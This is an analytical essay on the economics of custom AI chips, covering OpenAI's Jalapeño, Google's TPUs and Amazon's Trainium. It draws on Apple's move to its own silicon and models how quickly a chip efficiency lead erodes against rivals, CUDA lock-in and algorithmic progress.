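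Qualcomm came close to Apple by buying Nuvia, a start-up founded by former Apple chip engineers, for $1.4 billion in 2021 and building laptop processors around its work. In Tom's Guide's *Apple M5 vs. Intel Panther Lake vs. Snapdragon X2*, Qualcomm's fastest chip scores 4,070 on one core, compared with a little over 4,200 for the M5. Notebookcheck puts Qualcomm's chip 16–18% behind the M5.

Five years is a long lead in this industry, and several conditions helped Apple keep it.

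A laptop or phone battery can hold only so much energy. To browse for 16 hours, the Intel MacBook Air would have needed a battery of about 78 watt-hours, 55% larger than the one it had, in the same thin case. Customers could not have solved this by paying for more electricity.

Apple writes the operating system and the compilers, and it stopped selling Intel Macs, so developers had to adapt their programs to Apple's chips. Until they did, Apple's Rosetta 2 software translated programs built for Intel Macs. AnandTech measured translated programs at roughly 70–80% of full speed on many tests and at half speed on one. Notebookcheck ran into crashes and stuttering, but found that translated programs still ran faster than they did on the old entry-level Intel chips.

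**Volume.** The iPhone gave Apple a reason to design a new core every year and the sales to pay for it.

The M1 was the first personal computer chip made on a 5-nanometre process. Apple could get early access to TSMC's new processes because it placed very large orders. Intel was years late with its own 10-nanometre process, so Apple was competing with a merchant supplier that was unusually weak at the time.

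Apple's customers choose a whole device. Apple sells the M1 only in its own products, and few iPhone owners know which chip they have. This protects Apple when one of its parts is worse than a rival's. Apple sold its first 5G phone in October 2020, about a year and a half after Samsung. According to Apple's annual reports, iPhone revenue fell by 3% in the 2020 financial year and rose by 39% in the next. The pandemic affected both years, but many owners evidently waited for a 5G iPhone instead of switching brands.

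Apple's chip gave the Mac a lead of two to four times in performance per watt, but it didn't lift Mac sales for long. Mac revenue rose from $28.6 billion in the 2020 financial year to $40.2 billion in 2022, then fell to $29.4 billion in 2023, while Apple still had a clear efficiency lead. Working from home explains part of the rise and the fall. Apple also kept the margin it had been paying Intel, which doesn't appear in revenue.

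### Device makers that went another way

Samsung designed its own processor cores for several years and used them in its Exynos chips. It sold the same Galaxy phones with Exynos in some countries and Qualcomm's Snapdragon in others, so reviewers could compare the two directly. They found that the Exynos version of the 2020 Galaxy S20 was slower and had shorter battery life. Samsung had already closed its core design team in late 2019 and gone back to Arm's cores. It used only Qualcomm chips in the Galaxy S23 and S25, but put Exynos chips in many S24s.

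Samsung made Exynos in its own factories, which weren't the best available, while TSMC made the Snapdragon in the S20. When Qualcomm moved one of its designs from Samsung's 4-nanometre process to TSMC's in 2022, it claimed up to 30% better power efficiency. Anthropic would have to weigh the risk of a less efficient process if its early talks with Samsung lead to an order.

Like Apple, Google controls its phones' operating system and designs the phones themselves, and it has used its own Tensor chips in Pixels since 2021. But it sells only about 10 million Pixels a year, by analysts' estimates, against Apple's 200 million or more iPhones, and at that volume it would struggle to pay for an Apple-class core. Tensor uses Arm's standard cores. It still scored well below Qualcomm's best chip after TSMC took over manufacturing from Samsung in 2025, though general benchmarks poorly capture the AI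 features, such as speech recognition and photo editing, that Google mainly designs it for.

Huawei had the volume to compete, shipping 240 million phones in 2019, and TSMC made its Kirin 9000 on the same 5-nanometre process as Apple's M1. In September 2020, US rules stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips, and Huawei's revenue fell by 29% the following year. Huawei returned in 2023 with a Kirin made in China on a 7-nanometre process, as Apple was moving to 3-nanometre chips. Huawei had depended on a manufacturer it didn't control, as does every AI company that orders chips from TSMC.

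Apple struggled with the modem, the chip that connects a phone to the mobile network. It fought Qualcomm in court from 2017 to 2019, then paid $1 billion for Intel's phone modem business. The first iPhone with an Apple modem went on sale in February 2025. A modem has to work with hundreds of operators' networks and follow standards that Apple doesn't set, so Apple's control of its own software helped very little. Controlling the software helps a lab more with an inference chip, because the lab writes the model that the chip runs.

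Game console makers moved from custom chips to a shared supplier. Sony developed the Cell processor for its PlayStation 3 with IBM and Toshiba, and game developers found it very hard to program. Sony and Microsoft both used AMD chips for their next consoles, released in 2013, and again for those released in 2020. These consoles have a fixed power budget, an operating system the maker controls and customers who buy the whole device, but neither company has a chip its rival can't match. Sony still sold more than twice as many consoles as Microsoft in the 2013 generation, according to Microsoft's 2022 statement to Brazil's competition regulator. Because the hardware was so similar, the games probably mattered more than the chips.

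### The case for OpenAI as the next Apple

Friar's plan for one integrated system sounds a lot like Apple's strategy, and it extends to "AI-native devices". In 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay about $6.5 billion for io, a hardware company co-founded by Jony Ive, who led Apple's design for many years. TechRadar compares Jalapeño to the chips that made Macs wake instantly and run quietly, because it could make conversations noticeably faster for customers who never hear about the hardware.

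Friar says OpenAI builds its own parts where designing the pieces together brings a real advantage, and buys the rest. Apple takes the same approach, buying displays and memory from other companies, so OpenAI's long list of outside suppliers doesn't weaken the comparison.

TechRadar goes further, suggesting that the future may belong to companies that own most of the machine, "regardless of where the models themselves rank". This is hard to accept because a chatbot's model is most of what the customer pays for, whereas a laptop's processor is one part of the product. TechRadar also cites the custom chips of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta as support, but Apple's chips were valuable because its competitors had nothing as good. If every large AI company has an efficient chip, none of them gains a lead like Apple's from it.

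### Which of Apple's conditions hold for AI

Power limits phone makers and AI companies differently. Phones have to fit in a pocket, so all phone makers face roughly the same limit on battery size, and a rival can't make up for an inefficient chip with more energy. An AI company can if it finds more grid power, and the two-chip example showed that this can be the cheaper choice.

AI companies benefit even more than Apple did from controlling their own software. OpenAI doesn't have to persuade thousands of outside developers to rewrite programs for Jalapeño, because it writes both the models and the software that serves them. Customers send the same requests whichever chip OpenAI uses. This also lets OpenAI move back to Nvidia's chips if its own fall behind, as Apple moved to Intel.

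An AI company can recoup the cost of a custom chip with far fewer units than a phone maker needs, if merchant chips really are much more expensive. OpenAI plans about a million Jalapeños in 2027, which is tiny beside the iPhone's volume but far above the volume in the break-even example.

The analogy is weakest on that proviso. Apple beat Intel when Intel was stuck on an old process. Nvidia has the same 3-nanometre process as OpenAI and releases a new generation about every year, and the first results from its Rubin generation already roughly matched Jalapeño's per dollar. Apple's position in 2005, when the merchant supplier was improving faster, may be the closer precedent.

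Apple has also never sold its processors to competitors, while an AI lab without a good chip can rent one from Google or Amazon, as Anthropic does.

Companies that buy tokens are also less tied to their supplier than iPhone owners are, because they can compare sellers directly and switch without replacing their employees' devices. If OpenAI's models had been a year and a half behind, as Apple was with 5G, few of those companies would have waited. ChatGPT subscribers behave more like iPhone owners. They pay a monthly fee and have no token price to compare. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses a million output tokens, which cost $7 to serve at Rolfes's estimate, a chip that halved the serving cost would raise OpenAI's gross profit on that person from $13 to $16.50.

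A successful device would put more of OpenAI's customers in that position. It would also bring OpenAI into competition with companies that already have one. Google makes the software on most of the world's phones, has a leading model and has designed its own AI chips for over a decade, so it is closer to Apple's position than OpenAI is. The main difference from Apple is that Google lets its rivals use its chips.

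## Testing whether the advantage lasts

Apple's laptop chips kept a clear efficiency lead over Intel's for about five years. A custom AI chip needs a lead of similar length because its owner recovers the cost over the four or five years it stays in service.

An advantage lasts if it lowers the owner's costs or raises the price the owner can charge, and if rivals can't copy, buy or overtake it within the life of the investment. Management scholars have used similar tests for decades. In Jay Barney's 1991 version, a resource must be valuable, rare, hard to imitate and without a substitute.

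Custom chips can meet the first condition, because their owners avoid paying part of Nvidia's margin and the chips can produce answers fast enough to sell at a premium. But a chip only lowers the cost of work it can do. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If an inference-only chip had cut the cost of serving customers by 40%, Anthropic would have saved less than $1.2 billion. The same cut across all its computing would have saved nearly $3.6 billion. Research also involves a good deal of inference, so the saving from an inference chip would probably fall between those two figures.

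### How long a lead takes to disappear

Suppose a chip produces *r* times as many tokens per joule as the best chip its owner's rivals can get. The rivals' chips improve by a factor of *g* each year, while the owner's chip stays as it is. After *t* years the rivals' chips are *g*^*t* times as good as before, so they draw level when *g*^*t* = *r*. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln *r* ÷ ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño produced 1.7 times as many tokens per rated kilowatt as Nvidia's GB300. That lead lasts about nine months if rivals double their efficiency each year (0.53 ÷ 0.69 = 0.77 years), and about sixteen months if they improve by half.

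| Starting lead (*r*) | Example | *g* = 1.4 | *g* = 1.5 | *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Jalapeño over the GB300, counting whole racks | 9 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 1.7 | Jalapeño over the GB300, by rated power | 19 months | 16 months | 9 months |
| 3 | Google's planned Frozen v2 over the TPUs of 2028, low estimate | 39 months | 33 months | 19 months |
| 6 | Frozen v2 over today's TPUs, low estimate | 64 months | 53 months | 31 months |

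For hardware alone, *g* is probably between 1.4 and 2. Google's TPUs gained about 40% a year in peak arithmetic per watt over eight years, with the number format held constant. According to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon's next chip, Trainium4, will be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3 and should reach production in the second half of 2027. Trainium3 came out in December 2025, so Amazon is improving power efficiency by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

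Nvidia's pace is probably a little faster. Amazon began renting out Rubin systems on 1 December and says they have 2.5 times the inference performance of the GB300 systems before them. A Rubin package draws 1.3 to 1.6 times as much rated power as a GB300, so performance per rated watt rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 in roughly a year. In an April interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Jensen Huang said customers could count on the cost of a token falling tenfold every year. That rate would erase a lead of 1.7 times in under three months, but Amazon's figure for Rubin is far below it.

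A chip also loses part of its lead before it is installed. OpenAI measured Jalapeño's lead in August 2026 and plans to install most of the chips in late 2027, about 15 months later. If rivals improve by 50% a year, a lead of 1.7 times in August 2026 will shrink to 1.02 times by then.

The formula understates how long the advantage lasts in one respect, because it compares each side's newest chips, while companies compete with everything they have installed. If a rival doubles its installed power every year and each year's chips are 1.5 times as efficient as the last, its installed chips will average only 75% as many tokens per watt as its newest ones. That would extend the owner's advantage by about eight months, but the owner's own older chips, including GPUs it bought while waiting for its custom chips, would reduce this gain.

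An owner that keeps releasing better chips can hold its lead much longer. If its chips improve by a factor of *h* a year and its rivals' by a factor of *g*, a lead of *r* lasts ln *r* ÷ ln(*g* ÷ *h*) years. A lead of 1.7 against rivals who double their efficiency each year lasts more than three years if the owner improves by a factor of 1.7 a year, and it never ends if the owner keeps pace. A single chip therefore gives little lasting advantage, but a company that can repeatedly release good chips is much harder to overtake.

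### How often each company releases a chip

Huang told Patel that Nvidia would release Vera Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, and challenged him to find a custom-chip team that customers could rely on in the same way. The schedule is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Nvidia introduces a new architecture only every second year. Rubin Ultra is a larger version of Rubin, as the GB300 was an improved Blackwell.

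| Company | Latest chip | Next chip | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin (2026) | Rubin Ultra (2027), Feynman (2028) | One year |
| Google | Eighth-generation TPUs (first shipments 2026) | Ninth generation, no public date | Two to three years until 2025, then about one |
| Amazon | Trainium3 (December 2025) | Trainium4 (second half of 2027) | One to two years |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño (first systems due at the end of 2026) | Second generation, in large numbers in 2028 | Too early to know |

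Amazon raised its targets for Trainium4 during the year, from six times Trainium3's arithmetic speed and four times its memory bandwidth to ten times and five times, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report from Amazon's conference. The tenfold figure is for peak arithmetic speed with four-bit numbers. The doubling in power efficiency is a better guide to tokens per watt, and a rival would gain about as much by buying Nvidia's chips in the meantime.

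Amazon also releases variants between chip generations. Trainium3SR, which it announced in December, relies on fast on-chip SRAM and generates 2,200 tokens a second running Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon designed alongside the chip.

A company that depends on a run of good chips also risks a bad one. If each new design has an 80% chance of matching the best merchant chip, the chance of three matches in a row is about 51% (0.8³). Microsoft, Meta and Tesla have all had a chip that failed or came late. A company can cope with a miss if it can buy GPUs for that generation, but it loses its lead until its next chip.

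### What a rival can buy

A company that can't design a good chip may still be able to buy one. Google kept its best accelerators inside its own cloud for years. According to SemiAnalysis, Google's seventh-generation TPU was the first TPU to compete for other companies' inference work against chips that customers could buy outright. Google's customers now include several of its strongest competitors in AI.

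Anthropic is the largest outside customer for Google's TPUs. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had committed to more than a million of them, buying about 400,000 and renting the rest, and expects it to be using more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029. Meta has TPUs in its own data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Oracle (2026) announced in October that it would offer TPUs through its cloud, where they will arrive in 2027. No rival to Google's cloud had offered them before, according to Hale (2026) in *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*.

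OpenAI may be next, as The Information reported in the same week that the company planned to buy TPUs on undisclosed terms. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI: Google's TPU Moment* that OpenAI had advertised for an engineer to lead the tuning of its leading models for TPUs, for both training and inference. The purchase may still not happen. OpenAI rented some TPUs in 2025, but after a new deal with Nvidia it said that it had no current plans to use them.

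Amazon is following Google. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in the autumn that the company would sell Trainium chips outside its own cloud in 2027. Annapurna, the chip unit, is now separate from the cloud business and has its own profit-and-loss account, so its managers have a reason to sell to companies that compete with Amazon's cloud.

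Jalapeño is the exception. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, told Axios that OpenAI needed so many of the chips that he couldn't imagine when it would be able to sell them. CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Oracle also intends to install Jalapeño. Oracle runs data centres for OpenAI, so those chips may well be for OpenAI's own use. But a rival needs only a chip about as good as Jalapeño, and Rubin roughly matched it in output tokens per dollar in the first published results.

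Anthropic has shown how far a lab can get without making its own chips. Its models have led or tied for the lead for much of 2026, and it charges some of the highest prices in the industry. It also owns little infrastructure. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, and that by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. One supplier, Broadcom, will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

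Buying on this scale is also risky. Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. That is more than four years of revenue at Anthropic's August rate. A lab that designs its own chip avoids some of its suppliers' margins, but it also has to commit to wafers and memory long in advance. Forlini reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, so it seems unwilling to rent all its capacity indefinitely.

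### Huang's "100% Anthropic"

When Patel asked why large AI companies were moving to other chips, Huang answered that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend", and that the growth of both TPUs and Trainium was "100% Anthropic". He also blamed an early mistake of his own, saying Nvidia hadn't realised that a lab would need large investments from a supplier. Google and Amazon had made such investments in Anthropic when it needed money, and Anthropic used their chips in return.

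Six months later, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said the company had more than 100 significant TPU customers, including AI labs, financial firms and other enterprises, according to Haranas. Meta already uses TPUs and OpenAI plans to, so Huang's claim about the customers is out of date.

Anthropic may still account for most of the outside spending on TPUs. Parekh adds up $161.2 billion of five-year leases on TPU systems, $114.5 billion that Anthropic has committed to Google Cloud and another $125–150 billion that it may spend on TPUs between 2028 and 2031. The total is at least $400 billion, about half of all Anthropic's computing commitments, though the Google Cloud part may include other services. No other outside customer has disclosed anything on that scale. There is even less evidence of demand for Trainium beyond Anthropic, because Amazon hasn't started outside sales.

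Current orders are also a poor guide to how good the chips are. MBI Deep Dives' *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser* points out that in a shortage, buyers will sign with anyone who can supply computing power, so GPUs, TPUs and Trainium can all thrive. Orders will be a stronger test once buyers can choose freely.

### What Google gains and gives up

Google appears to be giving its rivals the advantage that, according to the five-step argument, it should keep. By 2025 estimates, work that cost a dollar on Nvidia's GB200 cost Google about 56 cents on its own TPU and cost an outside customer about 70 cents, ignoring the TPU's slightly lower speed.

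Suppose that Google and Anthropic sold identical models and that Google could serve every customer. If Google kept its TPUs to itself, Anthropic would run on GPUs at a cost of $1.00. Google could charge just under that, win all the business and earn 44 cents. If it sold TPUs to Anthropic, Anthropic's cost and the price of tokens would both fall to 70 cents. Google would then earn 14 cents, whether it sold the tokens or the chips.

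Google sells TPUs to Anthropic anyway, which suggests that it doesn't believe it is in that market. Many Claude customers would not move to Gemini for a lower price, Google is short of computing power, and Anthropic could turn to Trainium if Google refused to sell. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it shares in Anthropic's success. Under those conditions, Google would earn nothing by withholding a TPU that it could sell at a margin.

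Google Cloud's operating income rose to $11.12 billion in the third quarter from $3.59 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and its operating margin rose from about 24% to 36%. Google called TPU system sales a meaningful contributor to growth but gave no figure, and Kurian said growth was very strong without them. Morgan Stanley expects direct TPU sales of $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, according to 정 (2026), in *"TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*. Selling TPUs to outside customers also spreads the design cost over more chips and gives independent programmers a reason to write software for them.

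Supplying TPUs to Anthropic leaves Google with less capacity to run Gemini, though Ghoshal (2026) reported in July, in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, that Google still kept most of its TPUs for itself. Google also gives up the chance to be the only lab with a good alternative to Nvidia. Its remaining advantage is a cost about 20% below what its customers pay, for as long as it can keep charging the difference. That is a healthy margin for a chip seller, but a much smaller lead over Anthropic than the 44% Google would have over a rival limited to GPUs.

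### Copying with the help of AI

Copying an accelerator used to require hundreds of scarce engineers to design it and then write its software. AI tools are beginning to do parts of both jobs.

Amazon had AI agents run hundreds of experiments in parallel on the power use of Trainium4's circuits. According to 智东西, the work took less than a week instead of months and made one important circuit 30% more energy-efficient. 智东西 names the agents as a main reason for the higher targets, but that gain can explain only a small part of the increase. A circuit that is 30% more efficient uses 23% less energy, so if it accounts for a fifth of the chip's energy, the whole chip saves less than 5%. The speed matters more for whether the advantage lasts, since a rival with similar agents could find the same saving in a week.

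AI design tools shorten only part of a chip programme. AI helped OpenAI optimise Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits, but the whole programme will have taken roughly three years, of which initial design to tape-out took nine months. If better agents halved those nine months, a company that followed the same path would save only four or five months. Most of the remaining schedule depends on factories, memory makers and data-centre builders.

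Engineers also take knowledge with them when they change employers. MBI Deep Dives quotes a post in which Gavin Baker passes on a claim that Google has agreed to let Anthropic hire the TPU engineers it needs each year. If the claim is true, Anthropic, Google's largest customer, is learning from the people who built the chip while it assembles its own design team.

### AI-written kernels and the hold of CUDA

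Software has protected Nvidia from competitors better than its circuit designs have. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator, such as a matrix multiplication or a step of attention. A good kernel splits the work across the cores and has each piece of data ready when a core needs it. Nvidia and its customers have spent almost twenty years writing kernels and tools for CUDA. A customer that switches to another company's chips has to replace them, a barrier economists call lock-in.

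Huang gave Patel three reasons why developers stay with CUDA. It is so well tested that a bug is more likely to be in the developer's own code, several hundred million Nvidia GPUs can run that code, and every large cloud offers those GPUs. He added that Nvidia's engineers often make a lab's models run 1.5 to 3 times as fast. This help gives labs another reason to stay, but it also means that even leading labs lack enough people who can write excellent kernels.

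Patel objected that a kernel is unusually easy to check. A program can run it, compare its answer with a known correct one and time it, so an AI system gets quick and reliable feedback on every attempt. OpenAI has since reported some evidence for this. On selected attention and mixture-of-experts parts of its open model GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels for Jalapeño ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts.

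A whole model would gain less, speeding up by 1.2 to 1.3 times if the selected parts take half of its running time. The human code was also written for a chip that existed only as engineering samples, and years of work on Nvidia's GPUs have probably left less room for improvement there. OpenAI's other result is at least as relevant to lock-in: within two months, the team used the company's own coding models to get three open-weight models running at high speed on Jalapeño, though it hadn't planned for them.

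Outside developers are doing similar work for Google's chips. In the November AgentX tests, two start-ups that maintain popular serving software, Inferact and RadixArk, submitted the TPU results for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open. Google is also replacing its older software with software that works directly with PyTorch, the toolkit most AI researchers use. Shan and colleagues add that Nvidia has become slow to act on outside requests and that its lawyers held up one small driver feature for three months.

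CUDA is a weaker reason for a large lab to stay with Nvidia than it was two years ago. It is still a strong reason for the tens of thousands of smaller AI companies that Huang described, which have neither the engineers nor the spare computing power to tune kernels for several chips. MBI Deep Dives similarly argues that tuning the layers together is no longer a skill special to Nvidia once a customer controls most of them and has strong models to do the work.

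The AI tools that free OpenAI from CUDA also help its rivals. Nvidia uses AI to write kernels too, and it used agents to improve the GB300's performance when Google's TPU beat that chip. Anthropic can use Claude to get more performance from Trainium, and any company can do the same with an AMD GPU it bought last year. If part of a custom chip's lead comes from better code, rivals can now narrow that lead without new hardware.

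Baker expects lock-in to grow as labs design each model for one maker's chip network. A model that suits a GB300 rack would then run less efficiently on TPUs, however good the kernels are. On this view, finished models are getting harder to move between chips even as software gets easier to write. That holds back a lab that wants to switch suppliers at once, but the lab can design its next model for different chips.

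### Set against better algorithms

Labs also cut costs by changing the model and how they train it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a 1.7-fold chip lead equals about three and a half months of algorithmic progress (ln 1.7 ÷ ln 6 = 0.30 years).

Chips can still matter even when a new method brings a larger gain. If the method spreads to every lab at once, each gets six times as much from its hardware, and the lab with the better chip is still 1.7 times ahead. A method changes the ranking only while one lab has it and the others don't.

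| Who is ahead in algorithms | Overall lead of the company with the better chip |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.7 times |
| The rival, by two months | 1.26 times |
| The rival, by four months | 0.94 times (the rival leads) |
| The rival, by six months | 0.69 times (the rival leads) |
| The chip's owner, by four months | 3.1 times |

The table assumes that better algorithms make running models more efficient as quickly as they make training more efficient, which is only roughly true. The lag between closed and open models roughly indicates how long a method stays private. Open models trailed by about four months in early 2026, and at a sixfold pace, four months of algorithmic progress is enough to cancel Jalapeño's measured lead. Labs keep some methods private for longer, and open developers may catch up partly by other means, such as training on the answers of stronger models.

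A chip can help its owner find better algorithms, since researchers with more computing power can run more experiments. This favours chips that can train models. Jalapeño can't, but it may still help. In much of modern training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its answers, and this process is largely inference. A lab with cheap inference can afford more attempts.

### The case that each chip makes the next one better

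The best counterargument is that a rival can copy, buy or overtake one chip and still not catch up with the company that made it. OpenAI argues that it can design its models, products, software, chips and networks together and use what it learns from real work to improve each of them. Those improvements could then build on one another.

A $1 billion design adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip if the company installs a million and $20,000 if it installs 50,000. A large company can therefore afford new designs more often, which gives its chip and model teams more chances to fit their work together. Its designers can also learn from the company's own traffic how long real prompts are, how much earlier text users resend and how often agents pause, long before any public benchmark reflects these patterns.

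Whether a company's lead in chip efficiency lasts depends on small differences between its rate of improvement and its rivals'. Suppose a company's chips start out 1.3 times as efficient as its rivals', and the rivals' chips double in efficiency each year. If learning from its own work lets the company multiply its chips' efficiency by 2.1 each year, its lead grows to about 1.7 times in five years. If it multiplies efficiency by only 1.9 each year, the lead disappears over the same period.

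Google is the best place to look for such an effect, because it has had huge workloads of its own, designed several generations of chips and kept its teams working together for a decade. The peak arithmetic speed of one TPU rose about a hundredfold in the eight years to 2025, or 1.8 times a year. Nvidia's chief scientist says its GPUs became 5,000 times faster over 12 years, or about twice as fast each year. The comparison is loose, because the periods differ and Nvidia started from a less specialised design, but it gives no sign that Google learns faster. Nvidia has a version of the same cycle, since it sells more accelerators than anyone and its engineers work inside the leading labs, where they can see what the models need.

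Google's own demand lets it keep releasing chips through a bad generation or a slump, which few other companies can count on. MBI Deep Dives considers the TPU the safest of the large programmes because Search, YouTube, advertising and Gemini would justify new generations even if outside sales fell to nothing. Amazon's chips depend more on demand from Anthropic.

OpenAI has the traffic and the planned volume, but it has finished only one design. Its second chip should reach data centres in large numbers in 2028, the year Nvidia plans to release Feynman.
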